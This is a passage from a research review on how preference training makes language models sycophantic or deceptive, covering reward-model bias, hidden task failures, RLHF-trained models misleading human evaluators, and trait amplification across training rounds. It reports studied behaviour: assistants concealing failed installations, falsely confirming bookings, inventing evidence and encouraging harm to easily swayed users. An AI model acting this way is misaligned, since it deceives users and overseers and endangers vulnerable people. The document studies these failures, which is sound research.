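Here ε is the average gap between the actual and predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and all of these probabilities must lie between δ and 1−δ. If δ is 0.1 and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, Δ can be at most 0.22 below B. A difference that large would cancel the bias of 0.21 implied by the Arena votes, but not the 0.32 implied by HH-RLHF. A weak lean towards agreement therefore guarantees a positive reward gap only if the reward model fits people's choices closely.

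### Gaps in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues used three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to estimate that 30 to 40% of prompts have a positive gap. The share was similar for all three, so larger models were no better in this range. The companies behind major chatbots often use much larger reward models, which might do better.

The prompts came from a test set that Sharma and colleagues published. In some, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. The challenges produced slightly more positive gaps than the suggestions.

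The researchers did not control for the length or tone of the agreeing and correcting replies, so some gaps may reflect style. Some prompts also contain no mistake to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

In the best-of-N test described earlier, the sign of the gap predicted whether agreement rose or fell. Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning with PPO. The trained model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall, even though most measured gaps favoured correction. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a minority of prompts can cause such a rise if the model has more room to change on them. However, the comparison covered only one pair of models, and the PPO training may have used a different reward model.

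### Where selection helps accuracy and where it hurts

When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem and to adjust its feedback to what the user wanted to hear. The two procedures used different prompts and started from different models, so the reward model alone did not determine the outcome.

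A stronger test started with a model instructed to flatter. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply that Claude 2's reward model scored highest out of 4,096 still agreed with the user about 75% of the time. Choosing a truthful reply whenever one was available would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often chose a flattering reply over a truthful one.

Selection also removes the opposite error, contradicting a user who is right. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, when only one of two Arena replies did this, it lost 74% of the time. Wrongful agreement won 55% of the time, so Arena voters punish wrongful contradiction much more strongly than they reward wrongful agreement. When the user is right, a preference for agreement therefore makes the model more accurate.

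Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that data full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still train a model to agree in general, including with invalid claims. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones has to score agreement by its average success, which is positive in all three datasets. It would then favour agreement even on questions where the judges preferred correction.

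For the flu patient, a correction with an explanation should beat a reply that gives a number of days if the judge knows that antibiotics don't kill viruses, or if the patient seems willing to be corrected. The agreeable reply is more likely to win if the correction has no explanation, or if the patient has already insisted on taking the pills. Selection should also favour accuracy when the wrong reply contains an obvious mistake, but it should do much less to remove a small dosing error from a long and otherwise sensible answer.

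## What is learned when judges cannot check the answer?

People may accept an answer because it is right, because it pleases them, or because they cannot see what is wrong with it. Suppose the flu patient asks whether the antibiotics are safe to take with a heart medicine. The chatbot tries to search a database of drug interactions and fails, but replies that it has checked and found no problem. Even a patient who dislikes flattery has no reason to object, because the answer is short and confident and nothing in it shows that the search failed.

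This is still judge bias, and collecting more of the same judgements would not remove it, but the bias comes from missing information rather than a preference for agreement.

### Rewarding what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from judges who see only part of what the model did. Each judge forms a belief about the rest and compares answers by their expected reward under that belief, following the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model trained on these choices learns the apparent reward, which is the true reward averaged over everything the judge thinks may have happened.

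In a simplified version of one of their scenarios, with invented numbers, an assistant tries to install software while the user reads only a log. The installation fails. If the log shows the error, the true reward is −1, for the wasted time. If the assistant suppresses the error, the true reward is −2, because the user will have to discover the fault later. But a log that doesn't mention the installation could also mean that the assistant never attempted it, which is worth 0, and the judge thinks this is 90% likely.

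| | Judge sees | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error admitted | an error message | −1 | −1 |
| Error concealed | nothing | −2 | 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2 |

A concealed failure has an apparent reward 0.8 higher than a disclosed one and wins 69% of comparisons. With β = 1 and a moving reference, an assistant that starts by concealing 5% of its failures conceals 10% after one round, 74% after five and 99% after ten. The average apparent reward of a failure rises from −0.96 to about −0.2, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would see steady improvement, while the average true reward falls from −1.05 to almost −2.

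Training rewards the assistant for hiding a failure as long as the judge thinks it less than 50% likely that a blank log hides one. By the tenth round the assistant hides nearly every failure, so a judge who still puts the chance at 10% is using an old estimate that is now much too low. Lang and colleagues point out that a judge who knew the model's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. Real judges could get closer to that only if someone discovered the hidden failures and traced them to the assistant.

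Suspicious judges create a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message and has a true reward of 1. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves the success, but reading it is a nuisance, so the true reward falls to 0.7. A judge who thinks a blank log is only 50% likely to mean success values it at 0.5, and so prefers the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting past work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They call the first problem deceptive inflation. Making judges more suspicious discourages concealment but encourages overjustification.

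Their main theorem says that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best. (It assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees.) The proof is short. For any policy,

average apparent reward = average true reward + average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent reward than the truly best policy but a lower true reward. So the judge must overestimate its reward more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates this condition as a requirement that the judge's error be larger than the loss in true reward. In the example, the judge overrates concealment by 1.8, and concealment lowers the true reward by 1.

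Lang and colleagues also trained policies on small simulated versions of both scenarios. The policies switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. Since the simulated judges followed the theory's formula, these tests confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about human judges.

Developers could try to correct for what judges believe, an approach that *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops further. This isn't always enough, because if two outcomes look identical to the judge, no number of choices between them can reveal which one the judge would prefer if fully informed.

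### Real judges with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people, using two 7-billion-parameter models. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could compare approval with accuracy.

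They trained the models with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

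| Change after training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Accuracy | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty cannot explain its result. With the task-specific reward, readers judged the trained model's answers correctly less than half the time.

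The evaluators kept up their effort, with readers using their full three minutes for both versions and programmers spending slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained reading model argued more coherently for wrong answers and gave more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Wrong programs became harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy rose and the models' wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

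The people in this experiment only evaluated the models, which had trained on automated stand-ins for human judgement. The results show that habits learned from a crude stand-in can also fool people, but not how quickly a model would learn such habits from people directly.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading task. They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model lacked the information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models received no passage. Because the model could rarely work out the answer and the reward model could not check it, the model could learn little except persuasion.

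Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Arena-trained reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in their rerun of the original setup. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the gain, but the original decline also depended on Llama 2 or its prompts.

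Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because real judges also lack time to read everything. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this limit, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other help in checking arguments. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. The programming setup had a milder form of the same fault, cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions.

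The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, at least for the reading task, but it doesn't undo the finding that real people accepted more of these trained models' wrong answers. The rerun also fits the theory well. The same kind of training taught the model little useful when the passage was missing, and made it far more accurate when both models could read the passage. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that its effect is as large as reported when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

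### Automated judges

Language models used as judges often accept wrong answers, even though they can read a whole passage in seconds and hurried judges cannot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated judges, reports that one language model grading mathematics answers accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another judge accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

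Even the first judge accepts right answers far more often than wrong ones, so by the rule that Rad and colleagues tested, training on its verdicts should raise accuracy overall. The danger is particular kinds of wrong answer that a judge accepts almost every time. Adding judges is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models together provide about as much independent information as two. It also describes a judge that scored reasoning step by step but partly rewarded style. When researchers reworded a policy's answers, 43% of the reward the policy had gained in training disappeared.

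A judge's weakness matters only if the model produces answers that exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against automated judges. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit a flaw, the first one it exploited had the highest product of initial frequency and acceptance rate. Acceptance rate alone identified the first flaw in only six of those runs. Plain gradient steps favour common answers in the same way.

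### Users who are easily swayed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training.

In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentioned it. Over rounds of training, the assistant learned to confirm bookings it had not made, or to talk the user out of booking. This closely resembles the concealed installation error, except that here the user also dislikes being told about the failure.

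A traveller would eventually discover the missing booking, but only after the rating is in the data. *RLHS* (2025) focuses on this delay. The judge has to guess what will happen later, unlike in Lang and colleagues' scenarios, where the judge can't see part of what has already happened. In the *RLHS* method, simulated users act on the advice and see the result before they rate it.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, simulated users described an urge to do something harmful, such as misusing drugs. Some users rewarded encouragement, and short descriptions of their backgrounds hinted at which ones were easily swayed. Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

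Such a small minority can have this effect because selection works separately on each kind of prompt the model can tell apart. Suppose harmful encouragement has a reward gap of +1 with the 2% of users who are easily swayed and −1 with the rest, and starts at 5% for everyone. After five rounds with β = 1 and a moving reference, its rate reaches 89% for the easily swayed users and falls almost to zero for the others. The overall rate falls from 5% to 1.8%, so the model looks safer on average. If the model could not tell the groups apart, the majority's ratings would nearly eliminate the harmful replies for everyone.

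With 2% of users easily swayed, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not detect the change. Adding general safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, perhaps because it covered different situations. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations but led the model to discourage bookings more subtly.

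The use of simulated users limits these findings considerably. Language models played the users, mostly the same Llama model that the researchers were training, and the researchers' instructions shaped which replies the users approved. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one setting, in which harmful choices turned out well for the user, was unrealistic. They argue that the findings matter even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. The experiments show what training does if such users exist and can be recognized from their messages, but not how common they are. A model has less opportunity to target paid annotators, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

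### Competing for an audience

Advertisers and campaigners have a direct reason to train models on what audiences choose. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated competition for an audience in three settings, in which models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who compared two messages at a time and picked one. They judged the messages alone, so they could not check a claim against the source.

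In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the winning messages. In the second, whose results the table shows, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%. GPT-4o checked each message against its source for false or misleading statements.

| Contest | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false statements |
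|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Votes | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Votes | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Engagement | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Engagement | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False statements became more common in five of the six cases. The abstract's main figures sound more dramatic because they are relative. Its 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Two of the abstract's three main comparisons also pair a gain from one model or training method with a rise in falsehood from another.

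Most of these models can't have won mainly by lying. The Llama sales model made false claims in only about 0.3 more pitches per hundred. Even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for about 0.3 points of a 5.9-point gain. More likely, the audience liked vivid and specific messages, and these contained invented details slightly more often. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

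The rise in falsehood also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The trained models still won more often, and misleading sales claims increased by 18% on average in relative terms. False statements on social media rose by 9%, compared with 71% for the first audience. False statements in campaign messages did not increase on average. Populist rhetoric, which need not be false, increased with both audiences.

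In one test, real people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people. False claims were too rare to matter much in 925 comparisons, so the test doesn't show whether buyers favour pitches that contain them. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to reject an invented detail. A customer who bought the watch case would also eventually learn what it was made of, whereas the simulated audience never received the product.

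## Is preference training where agreeableness comes from?

A chatbot may have learned to agree with users from judges who rewarded agreement. It may also have learned this by imitating text, before any judge saw its answers. Selection on acceptance can explain only the agreeableness that preference training (RLHF, DPO and similar methods) adds.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers have disagreed for years about whether preference training makes models agreeable. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF did not change this tendency. In 2023, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no agreement in the pretrained models but clear agreement in later instruction-tuned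 ones. Sharma and colleagues meanwhile connected sycophancy to human preferences, and many attempts to reduce it start from that explanation.

### Scores at every stage

Settling the question requires the intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, which most developers don't release. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three benchmarks on every checkpoint of three models whose developers do release them: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

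- SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user insists on a wrong one.
- The opinion test, by Perez and colleagues, describes a user's background and views and counts how often the model takes the user's side. A model that ignored the description would score about 50%.
- ELEPHANT uses personal problems and opinionated statements. It counts replies that validate the user emotionally, avoid clear advice or accept a questionable premise.

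| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
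| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised four of the nine scores by an average of 4.2 points, lowered four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was +0.3 points. SFT had much larger effects. It added 27 to 35 points on ELEPHANT but lowered every SycEval score.

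The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much of the agreement on the opinion test was already present after SFT, because a neutral model scores 50%. If we count only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later agreement after SFT. Some changes on ELEPHANT were also larger than the averages suggest. Some of its prompts are Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training made OLMo 3 validate these posters more often (88% of the time, up from 74%) but accept their version of events less often (71%, down from 88%).

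The largest rise after SFT came from a later stage. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both finish with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which normally scores answers with an automatic check, such as comparing a number with the known solution. RLVR raised OLMo 3 from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test and by 4 points on SycEval, but changed none of Tülu 3's scores by more than 1.5 points. OLMo 3's published RLVR recipe also includes general chat prompts, with a language model judging the answers. Its rise could therefore come from a judge that favoured agreement, or from training on checkable tasks that changed the model's behaviour elsewhere, and the benchmark scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

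Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of agreeableness in the training data. In each model they found a direction of internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples.

This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consisted of arithmetic problems about invented people. Strengthening the direction made OLMo 3's answers only slightly more sycophantic. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data also activated the direction more than the rejected ones. Preference training learns from that difference, so counting examples is a poor way to measure its effect.

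### What counts as giving in

Another study of OLMo 3 seems to contradict these results. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to each answer. Some objections were mild ("Are you sure?") and others cited an expert or a textbook, but none named another answer. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% of the time after DPO.

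When the objection did name a wrong option, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The rate after SFT was already too high to rise much. SycEval's rebuttals always name a wrong answer, which may help explain why OLMo 3's score on it rose by only 3.3 points during DPO. Both studies found a rise for OLMo 3 and a fall for Tülu 3, from 11.4% to 7.0% in the test by Blank and colleagues.

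A rate of changed answers also mixes two quantities that Yao and colleagues measure separately. One is how firmly the model held its answer, and the other is how much the user's claim moved it:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model can adopt the user's suggestion only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the original answer's lead. If a base model's correct answer leads by 1 and the user's claim has a push of 1.5, the model switches. If post-training raises the lead to 3 and the push to 2.5, the model keeps its answer even though the user now influences it more. The rate of changed answers can therefore fall while deference grows.

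In 13 checkpoints from five lineages, Yao and colleagues found that deferring to claims and giving in to objections have different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. But base models mostly kept their answers when the user simply objected, without giving a reason or an alternative. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base did, including checkpoints that had been through SFT but not preference training. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

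Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found both habits before post-training in most lineages. Their method may explain the difference. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict they had written on its behalf, then had the user disagree. A model may drop such a verdict more easily than an answer it produced itself.

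In OLMo 3, an opposing opinion initially made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. This effect grew to 59 points late in pretraining, soon after the developers added data containing instructions and responses. Across lineages, the effect typically rose or fell by about 11 points between the base model and the final model.

Preference training had a clearer effect on which questions a model yields on. For Tülu 3 8B, Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly the final model would yield on each story. After accounting for behaviour without pressure, they could remove 85% of the remaining prediction error by using the DPO checkpoint's behaviour, but only 19% by using the behaviour of a different model trained from the same base. An average score can therefore stay level while preference training makes a model yield on some questions and stand firm on others. Selection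 that acts separately on each kind of prompt would have this effect, but other kinds of training could too.

### Agreement that no judge preferred

About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs came from delta learning, a method that involves no judging. Qwen3-32B, a large model, wrote every winning answer in these pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every losing one. The method relies on the larger model usually writing the better answer. The rise in OLMo 3 therefore doesn't by itself show that judges liked answers that give in.

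When one model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers, the reward that best explains the labels is

reward = log(probability under the winners' author / probability under the losers' author)

An answer gets a high reward simply for being more likely under the first model than under the second. In tests by Blank and colleagues, Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. With Qwen3-32B as the first model and Qwen3-0.6B as the second, giving in gets a reward of roughly log(13.6/0.6), or 3.1, and standing firm gets roughly log(86.4/99.4), or −0.1. The reward for giving in is more than 3 higher, even though nobody ever preferred that answer.

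Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 students from the same SFT checkpoint, each on answers from a different pair of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation among the students. The student gave in 38% of the time with the original labels, but only 0.6% of the time when the labels were swapped so that the small model's answers were preferred.

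The swap also lowered the student's accuracy on the full set of questions to 39%, from 56% after SFT, partly because the student copied the small model's wordy style and ran out of space before answering. A pair of OLMo 2 models separates agreeableness from ability better, because the smaller model is less accurate but gives in more often (46% of the time, against 27% for the larger model). The student trained to prefer the smaller model's answers gave in 17.9% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the student trained on the opposite labels. This difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the Qwen experiment.

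The data contained almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of OLMo 3's preference pairs had more than one turn, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Judging by these pairs, DPO should have made the model less agreeable.

This is a reason for caution when predicting the effects of training from preference data. The win rates for wrong agreement in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, for example, describe prompts like the ones in those datasets, and training can have the opposite effect in other situations. It is also hard to remove the cause by deleting bad examples. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked to the behaviour, without reducing it.

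### Who labelled the pairs

Human raters do not appear to have chosen the preferred answers in any of the three pipelines that Yang and colleagues examined. For OLMo 3, GPT-4.1 judged the half of the pairs that did not come from delta learning, which used answers from 23 models, and the developers added 10,000 synthetic conversations. A GPT model also judged the answers for Tülu 3. SmolLM3's data consists of Tülu 3's preference pairs and a version of them with answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B.

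Machines supplied the preferences used to train these models, so the small effect of preference training leaves open how much agreement human raters or users would have added. In one preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that the Stanford Human Preferences dataset activated the sycophancy direction less than either the models' SFT data or their preference data did, but they did not train a model on it.

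The source of the labels also seems to affect the result. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, the model gave in 21% of the time, compared with 38% after delta learning alone. They then replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, keeping the prompts and the starting model the same. DPO on the new data raised Tülu 3's rate from 11% to 27%, whereas DPO on the original data had lowered it.

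Each pipeline also made a single pass over a fixed set of 169,000 to 273,000 pairs, so no users reacted to the new model and no second round built on the first. Such a test can easily miss a small effect that would matter if repeated. With a moving reference, a rise of 0.1 in log-odds per round takes agreement from 80% to 82% after one round and to 92% after ten. However, four of the nine scores fell after preference training, and repetition could just as easily compound a fall.

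### A judge told to be supportive

An automated judge can favour agreement even when nobody asked it to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers picked 20 values because they were likely to have this effect. For each value, they used GRPO to train one copy of Llama 3.2 3B against a rubric that emphasised the value and another against a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the value agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts and those trained for its opposite on 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness,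 at 6 points.

A neutral judge led to 37.9%, so emphasising a value added only about 2 points to what ordinary training would have produced. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns agreement from a judge that rewards it, but not that automated judges usually reward agreement. The difference also grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and almost 3 after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off when training stopped.

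### Warmth without any preferences

Developers can also make a model more agreeable without a judge or comparisons. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the new replies. The dataset had only 1,617 conversations, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

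The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except in one small model, where they fell, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

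To check whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The researchers had predicted the result from human conversation, where warm people often avoid contradicting others. A model trained on human text may learn the two habits together, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other.

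If so, selection could reduce accuracy even when judges dislike false statements. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found moderately warm models more engaging, and training on such ratings would make a model warmer. The flu patient might then hear fewer corrections from a model whose judges had rewarded only kindness. The experiment does not rule out that earlier preference training played a role, because the five models had already gone through post-training and the link between warmth and agreement might have come from there.

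### Agreement passed down through SFT data

Chatbots write many of the answers that new models imitate during SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the SFT data they examined. If human raters had made one of those models more agreeable, the next model could pick up the habit from its answers, and a comparison of training stages would attribute it to SFT.

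A simple example shows how misleading that comparison could be. Each new model starts from a base that agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time. SFT on the previous model's answers passes on 90% of that model's rise in log-odds above the base, and preference training then adds 0.5:

new rise = 0.9 × previous rise + 0.5

The first model has no predecessor to imitate, and it agrees 29% of the time after preference training. By the tenth generation, agreement is 80% after SFT and 87% after preference training. The SFT checkpoint's score is then 92% of the preference-trained model's, which matches the lowest figure that Yang and colleagues found. Yet only preference training adds agreement in this example. If SFT passed on only half of the rise, agreement would level off at 29% after SFT and about 40% after preference training.

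None of these studies measures what fraction of agreeableness real SFT data passes on. Traits can spread through such data, as a habit of using goblin metaphors did in OpenAI's models. Roe and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models to test how well traits survive when models learn from model-written text.

The closest measurement for agreement comes from Blank and colleagues, who fine-tuned OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint to imitate the winning answers from its preference data, without showing it the losing ones. The rate of giving in rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, a little under half the rise that DPO produced. Imitating other models' ordinary answers can therefore make a model more agreeable. But the experiment does not show whether those other models were agreeable because of preference training. To find out, researchers could have the same model write one SFT dataset before its preference training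 and another afterwards, then train a copy of a base model on each and compare the results.

Text from earlier chatbots probably doesn't explain all of the agreeableness in pretrained models. The pretrained models that Perez and colleagues tested in 2022 had seen little chatbot text but still agreed with users. They could have learned to do so from human writing, in which people often agree with one another.

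## Do traits grow over repeated rounds in experiments?

Comparisons of training stages, like those by Yang and colleagues, can't show whether small effects add up over many rounds. The growth law predicts that a rewarded trait keeps spreading when the reference moves, and that a trait without a reward advantage changes only by chance. Few experiments have repeated the training often enough to test either prediction.

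### Planting a trait and copying it

Roe and colleagues deliberately gave models a trait, then trained them on their own outputs for many cycles. They used seven traits:

- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- hopelessness
- a superstitious belief in luck
- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
- pessimism about shares in the chip maker NVIDIA
- misalignment, which in their data meant reckless financial advice

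Roe and colleagues planted the trait with a short round of fine-tuning, sometimes on as few as 14 examples. GPT-4o-mini then rated the model's answers to 12 questions on two scales from 1 to 100, one for the strength of the trait and one for coherence. In one sycophancy question, the user plans to try essential oils instead of surgery. They counted a run as amplification if the trait score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points higher than just after planting. They chose 15 points to stay above the random variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

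In the first method, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the initial model to imitate the previous model's answers. Nobody chose among the answers, so this is close to the neutral case. The traits mostly persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 sampled answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and with enough data it lasted 20 cycles without growing. With only 30 or 40 answers per cycle, the results were erratic. Belief in luck grew when it had been instilled with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

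The second method used free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate how a model's text reaches its successors through the web. Roe and colleagues tried three of the traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs, or about 4%. In the clearest cases, each cycle used only 30 documents, and with 50 documents the trait stayed level or faded.

Sampling noise would produce roughly this pattern. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 is typically off by 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. Large rises should therefore appear occasionally in small samples and almost never in large ones.

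Growth by chance should also be hard to repeat. Roe and colleagues reran the answer-copying experiments with new random numbers:

| | Same planted model | Trait planted again |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 runs grew | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Bliss, luck and NVIDIA pessimism | 2 of 70 | 1 of 70 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness grew in more than half of the repeats from the same planted model, which is too often for pure chance, so something about those models favoured growth. The second column is less reassuring than it looks, because planting was unreliable. For hopelessness, 14 examples produced a score of 5, 16 produced a score of 40, and 18 produced a score above 80. A model planted again with the same number of examples often failed to acquire the trait, so the trait could not grow in later rounds.

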